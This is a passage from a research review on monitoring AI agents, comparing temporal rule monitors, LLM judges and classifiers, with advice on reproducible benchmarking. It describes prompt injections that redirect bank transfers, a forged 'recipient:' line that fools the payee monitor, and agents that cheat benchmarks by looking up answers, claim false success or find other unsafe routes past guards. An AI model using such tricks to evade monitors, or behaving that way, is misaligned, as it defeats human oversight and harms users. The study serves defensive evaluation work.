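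How tools are sorted into kinds also affects the results. Using keyword labels that contained errors, Kekatos and colleagues measured 61.6% detection and 31.7% benign firing on AgentDojo. When they kept the same rules but relabeled 54 tools by hand, detection rose to 79.9% and benign firing to 43.9%.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, with a median lead of one call. Kekatos and colleagues count these alarms as chances to prevent the attack. But the rules fire on any unapproved risky action, including one that the user requested. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and a planted instruction later makes it send money to an attacker, the rule fires on the bill payment. A guard that blocked only that call would have stopped the bill payment and let the transfer to the attacker through.

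### Two bank transfers

To separate harmful transfers from harmless ones, a rule has to use something other than the tool's name. Kekatos and colleagues illustrate this with two banking runs that make the same three calls:

| Call | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | Returns an invoice from a supplier | Returns a planted instruction to pay a sum to the attacker's account |
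| get_transactions | Returns past payments, including the supplier's account number | Returns the same payments |
| send_money | Pays the supplier's account | Pays the attacker's account |

The general rule on payments flags both runs because neither contains an approval. What distinguishes them is the provenance of the account number. The supplier's number appears in the bank's own records, while the attacker's appears only in the text of an email. The researchers therefore wrote a rule that every payee must already be known:

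□ ∀*p*. (transfer(*p*) → ◆known_payee(*p*)).

The monitor keeps a set of known account numbers. It adds any number that appears in a field labelled "recipient" or "sender", and it checks the set at each transfer. In both runs, it adds the supplier's number from the output of get_transactions, so the legitimate transfer passes and the transfer to the attacker doesn't. A rule that checks only the send_money call couldn't distinguish the two transfers without a list of payees supplied in advance.

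The researchers wrote a similar rule for AgentDojo's office environment. The rule allows email only to addresses that have appeared in a structured field, such as a list of meeting participants. The table compares each provenance rule with the general rule it refines. The last column is detection divided by benign firing, so a higher number means the rule separates the two kinds of run better.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged (%) | Harmless runs flagged (%) | Ratio |
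|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: payment without approval | 79.2 | 44.0 | 1.80 |
| Bank: payment to an unknown payee | 70.0 | 24.0 | 2.92 |
| Office: data sent without approval | 42.5 | 15.2 | 2.79 |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2 | 10.9 | 3.61 |

Each row is for a single rule, so benign firing in the bank is 44.0% here but 79.2% for all five rules together. Some of the lost detections may not be real losses, because a run counts as detected if the rule fires on any of its transfers. An attacked run therefore counts as detected even if the general rule fired only on a payment the user wanted.

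Only 25 of the GPT-4o banking runs are harmless, so the fall in the share flagged, from 44.0% to 24.0%, comes from five runs. Across the 22 models with published banking runs, the median fall was 8 percentage points. The paper also reports a very small *p*-value from pooled runs, in which 75 verdicts on harmless runs changed from flagged to clear and none changed the other way. That test adds little, because the payee rule can only remove alarms that the payment rule raises, so the direction of the change was certain in advance.

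The gain is also smaller when the other general rules stay in place, because many harmless runs still trigger one of them. With both provenance rules substituted into the full set, the firing rate on harmless runs across AgentDojo fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, and detection fell from 69.9% to 69.4%.

### A planted line in the monitor's history

The payee rule relies on the trace, and an attacker can write part of it. Kekatos and colleagues added one line naming the attacker's account to each of the 403 successful banking attacks that the rule had flagged. When the line looked like a structured record, such as "recipient:" followed by the account number, the verdict changed to "known payee" in 94.0% of the runs. The same line worked equally well in a quoted or forwarded message. In the office environment, the verdict changed in 99.0% of 203 runs. Mentioning the account in an ordinary sentence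 had no effect, because the script doesn't read ordinary sentences as records.

The agent's behaviour in these traces was already fixed, so the planted line deceived only the monitor. An attacker who has already persuaded an agent to make a payment could use the same message to get the guard to approve the payment.

An obvious repair is to trust only values that come from a tool's result, but this isn't enough, because the planted line can itself look like a tool's result. The office rule already had this restriction when the attack defeated it. Kekatos and colleagues instead require the value to answer a lookup that the agent actually made. If *t* identifies a particular call, a payee *p* becomes known at an event only if

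∃*t*. (result(*t*, *p*) ∧ ●lookup(*t*)).

The condition requires the event to be the result of some call *t*, and the event just before it to be the agent's own lookup *t*. In the attacked banking run, get_transactions is such a lookup, so the supplier's number counts. The attacker's number does not count because the planted line is not the result of any call. With this condition, the planted lines changed no verdicts, and detection and benign firing stayed the same.

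The repair holds only against the attacks the researchers tried. They acknowledge that it fails if an attacker can forge a matching lookup or take over the tool that answers it. It also depends on which calls count as lookups. When the agent calls read_inbox, the genuine result includes any email the attacker sent, so the rule has to exclude the inbox from its trusted sources. Bank records aren't fully safe either, because the rule accepts past senders as known payees. An attacker could send the user a very small payment and appear in the next genuine list of transactions.

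Kekatos and colleagues propose further conditions, such as requiring explicit confirmation for every new payee, but the published traces lack the fields needed to test them. Their experiment also shows that testing such rules only on unmodified traces can miss an unsound rule. The original and repaired rules gave identical results on those traces, and only an attack on the monitor itself revealed that one of them was unsound.

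### Monitors against judges

Keyword lists, provenance rules and general approval rules are all rule-based checks. Several 2026 studies compare rules with LLM judges on the same runs, and which performs better depends on the task.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods on 152 runs in which agents used skills. In 72 of those runs, the agent broke a rule in the skill's documentation. In one, an agent processing video from a car used its estimate of the camera's motion without validating it, although the rules required validation first. The agent did validate the final output, so every step looked normal. The paper's own system, also called VIGIL, is a temporal monitor in which a language model translates the documentation into rules about the order of calls and the values they share, and a solver checks the trace against those rules. The other methods were AgentSpec, Progent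 (which permits only listed calls and arguments) and Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge that read the whole trace.

The researchers also applied the four methods to 629 of AgentDojo's GPT-4o runs. The benign firing rates below follow from their counts.

| Method | Skills: violations flagged (%) | Skills: harmless runs flagged (%) | AgentDojo: violations flagged (%) | AgentDojo: harmless runs flagged (%) |
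|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 95.8 | 10.0 | 99.3 | 10.6 |
| AgentSpec | 47.2 | 15.0 | 96.7 | 12.5 |
| Progent | 55.6 | 58.8 | 95.0 | 14.9 |
| LLM judge | 66.7 | 6.3 | 99.0 | 10.3 |

On AgentDojo, all four methods did about equally well because a single call usually shows the violation. On the skill runs, where violations often depend on an earlier step, AgentSpec missed about half of them. Progent flagged 47 of the 80 harmless runs because its lists didn't include every safe command. The judge raised the fewest false alarms but missed 24 violations.

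The comparison somewhat favours VIGIL. It used only runs that a language model had selected because their documentation stated an enforceable rule, and a rule checker suits such runs best. Li and colleagues also configured the competing systems themselves. Their analysis of VIGIL's errors is more informative than its lead over those systems. VIGIL missed a run in which a script created an archive without encrypting it and deleted the original, because both steps happened inside the script. It raised a false alarm because the language model had translated a rule about bulk calendar changes into one about any calendar change. When the researchers removed the calls' argument values from VIGIL's input, its detection rate fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, slightly below the judge's.

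In *StepShield* (2026), the judge detected 95.4% of misbehaving runs and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones, while a set of pattern rules detected 86% and flagged 78%. Only 8.1% of the test runs were misbehaving, so about 60% of the judge's alarms were correct, compared with 9% for the pattern rules. The comparison shows that broad patterns are a poor monitor, but it didn't include rules about order or provenance.

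### What the judge reads

A judge's performance also depends on its input. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote a script that handles customer support cases correctly, then inserted one fault at a time, such as issuing a refund without checking the customer's eligibility. This produced 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones with known errors. Mohammadi compared eight hand-written rules with judges based on two small open models, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters.

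| Method | Faulty runs flagged (%) | Correct runs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rules | 66.7 | 0 |
| 14B judge, shown only the request and final reply | 61.3 | 33 |
| 14B judge, told to check each step | 85.7 | 0 |
| 8B judge, told to check each step | 99.0 | 100 |

The 8B judge had the highest detection rate, but only because it flagged every run, including the correct ones. The judge that saw only the reply could not detect four of the six kinds of fault, because they leave the reply unchanged. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind. Mohammadi compared each faulty run with the correct run it came from and found that the judge flagged the correct runs just as often, so its detection rate for these faults was zero after subtracting false alarms.

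The rules caught every fault of four kinds and none of the other two. One of the missed kinds was fetching the order again instead of reading the refund policy. Mohammadi later wrote a rule requiring a fixed order of calls, and it caught all 50 of these faults without flagging any of the scripted correct runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that had passed the original rules. Scripted correct runs all follow the same order, so they can't be used to measure how often a strict rule flags harmless variation.

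### Order over long traces

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) splits the work between a language model and a temporal monitor. The model reads each step and labels which simple facts are true, such as whether a package has arrived, and the monitor checks the order of those facts. The researchers tested this on agents' logs from three simulated settings: a delivery network, a kitchen and a science laboratory. Small models that only labelled facts for the monitor did better than much larger models that judged the whole log. Giving the judges the correct facts for every step didn't reliably help them, which suggests that their difficulty was in reasoning about order.

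However, the design gives the monitor an advantage. The same monitor, given perfect facts, produced the answer key, so the combined method could lose points only by mislabelling a fact. A judge could also lose points by interpreting the English version of a rule differently from the monitor.

A separate experiment with artificial traces isolates the problem better. The models had to determine whether one event eventually followed another, with up to 1,000 steps between them. Smaller models started to fail at a gap of about ten steps. The strongest models handled this simple rule, but with more complex rules they became less accurate over long gaps and when they had to check more rules at once.

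### Statistical detectors

Instead of using rules or judges, researchers can train a classifier on past runs to recognize likely failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies runs in which a customer service agent claims success but has failed. When each method could flag 10% of the runs for human review, a small classifier found 72% of the false claims, and the best LLM judge found 13%. The classifier took about 1 millisecond per run, and the judge took about 4 seconds. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it needs labelled runs for training.

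*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) shows how precision and recall can mislead when most runs fail. Its monitor learns a map of states from recorded runs and raises an alarm when an agent keeps looping. On one set of coding runs, it caught 95.5% of failures (recall), and 85.9% of its alarms were correct (precision). But its lift was only 1.02, meaning flagged runs failed 1.02 times as often as runs in general. About 84% of all runs must therefore have failed, so flagging every run would have been nearly as precise. A stricter threshold produced no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures.

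### The approaches side by side

None of these studies includes a sandbox among the methods it compares. A sandbox produces no verdicts, so it has no detection rate to compare. Its place in the table is based on how it works rather than on a head-to-head test.

| Approach | What it sees | When it acts | What it misses | Cost | Does the verdict repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Attempts to cross its boundary | As the action happens | Harm inside the boundary or over a permitted connection | Set-up work; slower or incompatible software | It gives no verdict, but the same boundary applies every time |
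| Per-call rules | The proposed call and its arguments | Before the call | Harm that depends on earlier calls or on meaning | Milliseconds per call; someone must write the rules | Yes |
| Temporal monitors | The order of events and the values they share | Before the call or afterwards | Events missing from the log; the meaning of text | Usually under a second; rules and logs take more work | Yes, for the same rule and log |
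| Probabilistic monitors | The current state, and how past or simulated runs continued | Before a likely violation | Behaviour absent from those runs | Many recorded runs, or extra model queries at each step | Yes with a fixed learned model; no if it samples new continuations |
| LLM judges | Whatever part of the trace they receive, including text | Usually afterwards | Steps they don't receive; order over long gaps | Seconds and a model query per trace | Not reliably |

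These approaches overlap. AgentSpec can call a function that searches the whole history. Xiao and colleagues describe commercial guardrails that match patterns such as one call followed by another but lack a formal definition of what a rule means.

The last column doesn't show a difficulty with VIGIL and similar systems. VIGIL's solver always gives the same answer for the same rule, but a language model writes the rule and might translate it differently a second time. A researcher can avoid this by saving the translated rules. Saving the prompt isn't enough to make a judge's results repeatable. Mohammadi removed deliberate randomness from the reply-only judge by setting it to choose the most probable word each time. But after an update to the software that runs the model, the rates at which the same prompt flagged the same faults fell from between 34% and 76% to between 20% and 26%.

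### Figures that cannot be compared

Two of the studies above use GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs, but their detection rates don't show which method is better because the rates measure different things. Li and colleagues counted violations of policies they wrote, and AgentSpec detected 96.7% of them. Kekatos and colleagues counted successful attacks, and their five general temporal rules detected 70.1%. The harmless runs probably differ too. Li and colleagues have 329 of them, while Kekatos and colleagues found only 123 usable runs without a planted instruction. The larger set may include runs in which the agent ignored the planted instruction.

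Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, doesn't transfer between studies either, because it depends on how common harmful runs are. The judge in *StepShield* has a precision of 60% when 8.1% of runs are harmful. If it flagged the same share of harmful runs and the same share of benign ones, its precision would be about 94% in a set where half the runs are harmful.

Even agreement between two methods can be misleading. Elkoussy and Perez's rule for whether an answer is based on the agent's files agreed with an LLM judge on 77.6% of answers. But both usually said no, with acceptance rates of 20.9% for the rule and 6.4% for the judge. Two unrelated methods with those rates would agree by chance on

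0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 0.754,

or 75.4% of answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or about 0.09.

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient. Their figures don't support this. If the judge had accepted only answers that passed the rule, the judge and the rule would have disagreed on 14.5% of answers, the difference between their acceptance rates. They disagreed on 22.4%, so the rule must have rejected about 60% of the answers the judge accepted.

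Dantas and colleagues met the same problem when they reviewed the field. They found results in such different units that they described them individually instead of combining them, and they gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. They also cite an experiment that shows why detection on stored runs can't predict the effect of a live guard. The guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

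### Combinations

Combining two methods is useful if they miss different faults. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested this by inserting faults into runs of medical agents. A rule checker caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. If their misses were unrelated, both methods would be expected to miss about 4% of the faults (0.29 × 0.13), which is close to the 3% they did miss. The benchmark's grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

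In Mohammadi's experiment, combining the step-checking judge with the eight rules in the same way would have caught 259 of the 300 faults, only two more than the judge caught by itself. Nearly all the remaining faults were false promises in the reply to the customer. The rules didn't cover the reply, and the judge rarely checked it. A judge with a separate instruction to compare each promise with the trace would help more than additional rules about tool calls.

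Adding a second method usually also adds false alarms, because either method can flag a harmless run. This matters less if the methods do different jobs. A lightweight classifier can choose which runs a person should read, or a language model can label events and a temporal monitor can then check their order, as in the system of Alamdari and colleagues.

Monitors and judges both depend on the record of a run, so they can both miss an action that the record omits. A sandbox can limit the damage from such an action. In the run that VIGIL missed, the monitor received no event for the deletion, but a sandbox would have limited the deletion to the experimenter's copies. A sandbox offers much less protection against the fraudulent bank transfer if the agent needs a connection to the bank to do its job. In that case, the payee rule has to distinguish fraudulent transfers from legitimate ones, using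 a history that the attacker can't write to.

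## Shared frameworks, baselines and reproducible comparison

Many of the figures in the previous section don't match because each research group built its own tasks, tools and scoring. A shared framework is software that lets groups reuse these parts. It usually fixes the task, tools, sandbox, scorer and log format, so a second group can repeat an experiment with a different model or monitor.

Repeated runs still differ because language models choose their words partly at random. Providers can also change a model without changing its name. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that some providers swapped the model behind the same address without notice. Outside services change too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced seven recorded agent failures to broken tasks, including web tasks that ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs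 (tests that block automated visitors).

### Inspect, Harbor and HAL

Inspect divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. In a test of the rule about approved deletions, each dataset item would contain a user's request and the files to copy into the sandbox. The solver would be the agent, and the scorer would search the trace for unapproved deletions. Another researcher could replace any one of these parts and keep the other two.

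The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and Inspect can also run external agents such as Claude Code. The sandbox is a setting in the task. The institute's list of add-ons, *Inspect Extensions*, includes packages for Kubernetes, several kinds of virtual machine and commercial cloud services, as well as tools for searching transcripts.

Changing the sandbox setting can change more than the researcher intended. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* describes packages for the cloud services Modal and Daytona. The Modal package doesn't support tasks made of several connected containers, so researchers can't simply move an agent and its practice server there. If a researcher doesn't specify the sandbox's software, Modal's default includes the Python version on the researcher's own computer. Two researchers could therefore run the same agent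 with different Python versions without noticing.

Inspect's scoring has a similar problem. When a language model grades the answers, the default grader is the model under test, so comparing two models also means using two different graders unless the researcher specifies one for both.

Harbor began as the software for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Each Harbor task consists of an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution. According to *COMPOSITE-Stem* (2026), a benchmark built on Harbor, each run starts in a new sandbox. Harbor runs the agent, then the tests, and saves the score and logs.

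Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, used this format to reduce the work of connecting agents to benchmarks. Connecting *m* benchmarks to *n* agents separately can take *mn* pieces of software. If each benchmark and each agent connects once to Harbor, *m* + *n* are enough. For 80 benchmarks and 22 agents, roughly what Harbor supported in May 2026, that is 102 connections instead of 1,760. To check that conversion hadn't changed a benchmark, the researchers ran the same agent and model on the original and Harbor versions and compared the scores.

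The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) combined a framework with a public ranking. Its software accepted any agent wrapped in a short Python function, ran it on hundreds of virtual machines, and recorded its model calls and costs. Kapoor and colleagues used it to test nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000, and published the logs. They used a language model to help search the logs and found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the task.

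| | Inspect | Harbor | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of a task | Dataset, solver, scorer | Instruction, environment, tests, solution | Task data, evaluation logic, scoring procedure |
| Agents | Built-in or external | 22 supported in May 2026 | Any agent with a short Python wrapper |
| Sandboxes | Docker, Kubernetes, virtual machines, cloud services | Several, including Daytona, Modal and E2B | None (local), Docker or Azure virtual machines |
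| Library | Over 200 evaluations | More than 80 benchmarks | Nine benchmarks in the 2025 paper |
| Particular strength | Interchangeable parts and sandboxes | Many agents on many benchmarks | Costs and logs published with the scores |

### The effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensing the conversation when it gets long.

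The table shows the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and the higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100. The apparent effect of the reasoning effort setting also depends on the harness. It seems large with the Standard harness but is only about three points with the Provider Adapter, partly because those scores have almost no room to rise.

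OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at every step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra also showed that the effect can be large.

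Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its developer's own features. Comparing scores across harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated example, which TNW had also published: Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter was compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

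In other experiments, the harness mattered much less. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared harnesses for coding agents by counting the tasks that passed in one run and failed in another. On a set of hard tasks, changing the harness flipped 13% of outcomes at the median, the same share as repeating the run unchanged. Changing the model flipped 26%. Shi and colleagues tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, each with two harnesses, and estimated that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. That ratio depends on the choice of models, which ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Among models of similar ability, the harness would account for a larger share of the difference.

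The contrast probably depends on what the harness removes. A coding agent with different tools can often reach the same result, while an agent that loses its earlier reasoning has to start again. In a safety experiment, an agent that loses track of earlier steps might forget that the user refused permission. OpenAI's models attacked infrastructure far less often with a production harness, so researchers can't assume the effect on safety is small. They need results from at least two harnesses to make a claim about the model itself.

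### Baselines for a safety result

A detection rate means little by itself, because even a useless monitor can look good in some experiments. Four baselines on the same tasks rule out the most common reasons:

| Baseline | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| The agent with no defence | The attacks would have failed anyway |
| A simple rule applied to each call, such as a list of forbidden tools | The new monitor only recognises risky tool names |
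| An LLM judge that reads the same traces | An existing model would do as well with no new rules |
| Task success with and without the defence | The defence prevents harm only by preventing work |

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) shows why a defended agent should be compared with an undefended one. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a web browser against hand-written, multi-step manipulation attacks, and none of the 140 attempts succeeded. Any defence added to those agents, even one that did nothing, would therefore have had a perfect record.

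The simple rule is just as important, as the keyword list in the previous section showed for the five temporal rules of Kekatos and colleagues. To keep the comparison fair, researchers who adjust the new monitor on a set of practice runs should adjust the simple rule and the judge's prompt on the same runs.

Researchers should report task success separately from safety and measure task success on both attacked and harmless tasks, because an agent may resist an attack but then abandon the user's request.

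*NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions for agents that manage computer networks, compares an undefended agent with defences in the prompt, a fixed list of allowed tools, and a gate that also uses information about the request. Some scenarios include approved changes, so researchers can count how often a gate blocks legitimate work.

Running an agent that does nothing is a useful test of the scorer. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reported that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. An agent that does nothing also makes no forbidden calls, so it could get credit for both safety and success.

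### How many runs a comparison needs

The five general rules fired on 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, or 29.3%. With so few runs, the true rate could be quite different. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with such a count. Let *n* be the number of runs, *p* the observed rate and *z* = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The middle of the interval is

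(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

and the interval extends on each side by

[*z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*)] × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²)).

For 36 firings in 123 runs:

- The middle is (0.2927 + 0.0156) / 1.0312 = 0.2990.
- The margin is (1.96 / 1.0312) × √(0.001683 + 0.000063) = 0.0794.

The interval therefore runs from 22.0% to 37.8%. If another monitor fired on 25% of a different set of harmless runs, this count would not show that the other monitor was better.

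For larger samples, the margin is close to *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To get a margin of 3 percentage points at the same firing rate, a researcher needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.293 × 0.707 / 0.03²,

or about 880 runs, seven times as many as Kekatos and colleagues had. Repeating the same tasks is a poor way to reach that number. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, so 880 runs would repeat each one about nine times. Repeats of one task tend to turn out alike, while the formula assumes that every run is independent. The resulting interval would be too narrow for a claim about new tasks.

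Comparing two monitors takes fewer runs if both monitors check the same runs. Suppose monitor A fires on 29% of harmless runs and monitor B on 24%, and a researcher wants to estimate the difference to within 3 percentage points. This takes about 1.96² × *v* / 0.03² runs, where *v* measures how much the result varies from run to run.

- If each monitor reads separate runs, the variation in both rates counts. Then *v* = 0.29 × 0.71 + 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.388, and each monitor needs about 1,660 runs.
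- If both read the same runs, only the disagreements count. Suppose A alone fires on 6% of runs and B alone on 1%. Then *v* = 0.07 − 0.05² = 0.0675, and about 290 runs are enough for both.

Runs that set off both monitors, or neither, cancel out of the difference. The saving is smaller if the monitors disagree more often.

Pairing also helps with live agents, because a researcher can run each task with and without a defence. But the agent's own randomness also changes some outcomes. In Liu and Han's experiment, repeating a run changed the outcome on 13% of the hard tasks. With one run per task in each arm, a defence that did nothing would seem to change about one in eight of those outcomes. Repeating each task several times in both arms lets the researcher separate the defence's effect from this variation.

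### Reusing published traces

Published traces let researchers test a new monitor cheaply, and anyone with a rival rule can apply it to the same runs.

Researchers can also use old traces to answer new questions. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) reanalysed data from GAP, a benchmark that tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. The data included 4,855 responses whose text was labelled safe, but the published file also recorded that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 of these cases (20.6%). In 997 of those 1,002 cases, the agent had refused the request in its reply. The published safety scores for the text do not reflect these tool calls.

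Traces also show how much a score depends on how researchers grade the runs. Masters and colleagues applied different grading rules to the same τ-bench runs. Scores changed by up to 16.9 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, one system submitted no answer to 50 of the 500 tasks and another to four. The gap between them was 15.6 points if missing answers counted as failures and 13.3 if they were excluded.

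Readers rarely get enough information to notice such differences. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular repositories of training and evaluation software. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score.

Replay can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal or how newer agents behave. In Kekatos and colleagues' main analysis, the AgentDojo runs came from GPT-4o, and a more capable agent may use different sequences of calls or write scripts that hide them. Replay also repeats any mistakes in the record.

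### Audits of agent benchmarks

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found such mistakes in HAL and in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, using only the files their maintainers had published.

On 41 of HAL's airline tasks, a general-purpose harness scored 13 points lower than a harness written for the benchmark. The gap arose because many of the general harness's conversations were never graded. The benchmark grades a conversation only when it formally ends, for example when the agent transfers the customer to a person or the simulated customer signs off. The general harness often sent a last message and stopped without either, so HAL recorded the conversation as a failure. Only 51% of its conversations were graded, compared with 98% for the specialised harness. When Liu graded the rest by the same rule, the general harness's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and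 the overall gap closed, though it still trailed for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points.

Another error affects anyone who wants to replay HAL's traces. To find out what the database should look like, the grader runs the reference solution in the agent's own environment, which adds the solution's steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found these added steps in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the complete reference solution appeared even though the agent had called no tools. A monitor that read such a record could flag the agent for a booking change it never made.

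HAL had also counted some costs twice. Its maintainers confirmed all three problems and added warnings to the website within five weeks, but did not change the stored numbers. The records are hard even for an auditor to interpret. Liu's first analysis overlooked 73 conversations that had a grade, and he published a correction.

New scoring code can also change a ranking. An announced correction to τ²-bench's banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another case, the re-grading program misclassified four files and rebuilt the environment without the user's tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program finished without reporting an error.

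Agents sometimes fail because the task itself is broken. When Shi and colleagues assembled a set of difficult tasks, human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. One test required log messages in a format that the instructions didn't specify. In four other tasks, the connection to Harbor did not trigger the events that the test was waiting for, so every agent ran out of time. A shared framework removes many differences between research groups, but a mistake in it affects everyone who uses it.

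Other audits have produced ways to check for these faults before release. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) offers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, many of them prompted by poor isolation, which may, for example, let an agent reach the reference solution. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes software that checks for contradictory instructions, impossible tasks and other defects. Zhu and colleagues' checklist covers the task, the scoring and the report.

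### Attempts to reproduce safety results

Repeating a safety experiment is harder than grading its traces again, because the original model may no longer be available and the attack text may be secret. Saban tried to check papers that had reported success rates of 42% to 98% for attacks on agents that operate a computer. Many of those figures came from retired models or from the most vulnerable model a paper tested. Saban's own attacks failed in all 140 attempts described above, which puts the upper limit on their success rate at 2.6% with 95% confidence.

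The earlier papers may still be right, because the newer models may be more resistant and Saban's hand-written attacks may be weaker than the originals, some of which were optimised by machine. Saban attributes most of the published success to that optimisation, but no one can test this explanation properly without the text of the original attacks. The result also doesn't show that the models are safe, since malicious skills succeeded against the same two models in up to 100% of attempts on coding tasks.

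By contrast, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AgentDojo experiment in which Progent, the system of permission lists from the previous section, withstood an attack designed specifically to defeat it. But the experiment used one small model and one family of attacks, and left out the travel tasks because the agent kept getting stuck in long loops.

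*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilds publicly reported failures as controlled experiments and adds matched controls to test whether a suspected cause contributed to the harm. There was no such comparison for Anthropic's July incidents.

### Contamination and misuse

Publishing every task and trace makes a result easier to check, but it can spoil the benchmark because the answers may end up in a model's training data, or an agent may look them up during a run, as some did in HAL's experiments. HAL encrypts its published traces and provides a script with the passphrase. This probably keeps readable answers out of automatically collected training data, though a person or a capable agent could still decrypt them. Keeping tasks private protects them better but makes results harder for outsiders to check.

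Publishing attack text can also help real attackers. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), which reports defects in an earlier security benchmark, sets out a policy of releasing software and methods first and withholding the full attacks until final publication. Saban's experience shows the drawback of keeping such text secret permanently.

Studies of temporal monitors can avoid much of this conflict. A monitor usually needs the order of the calls and the values they share, but not the wording that persuaded the agent. Researchers could publish traces without that wording and replace each real account number with its own invented number, used consistently throughout, so that a rule about known payees would give the same verdicts. Testing an LLM judge would require the full text, which researchers could share with people they have vetted. If they also publish a cryptographic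 hash of the withheld file, recipients can confirm that they have the right version.

### What to publish

The following list combines recommendations from Liu and from Masters and colleagues with the particular needs of experiments on monitors:

- The task files, the exact version of the sandbox's software, its network rules, and a reference solution that shows the task can be completed safely.
- The model's full name, the provider, the dates of the runs, and the settings for randomness and reasoning effort.
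- The harness's code, system prompt and limits, with a description of what the model can remember between steps.
- The rule in words and as a formula, the monitor's version, and the list that sorts tools into kinds of action. For an LLM judge, the model, the prompt and every verdict.
- Results for the undefended agent, a simple per-call rule and an LLM judge, with task success with and without the defence.
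- The number of runs that the researchers started, lost to errors, graded and excluded, with reasons for the exclusions.
- The counts behind each percentage, an interval, the number of different tasks and the number of repeats. For two monitors, also the number of runs that each one alone flagged.
- The traces, with as many as possible of the twelve fields from the earlier section on recording. Each action should carry a label for the agent, the simulated user or the grader, and refused calls should stay in the record.
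- The scorer's version and, after any re-grading, a table of the old and new scores. A file of known errors should accompany the data, because someone who has already downloaded the traces may never see a warning on a website.
- A description of anything withheld, the reason for withholding it, and a fingerprint of the missing files.
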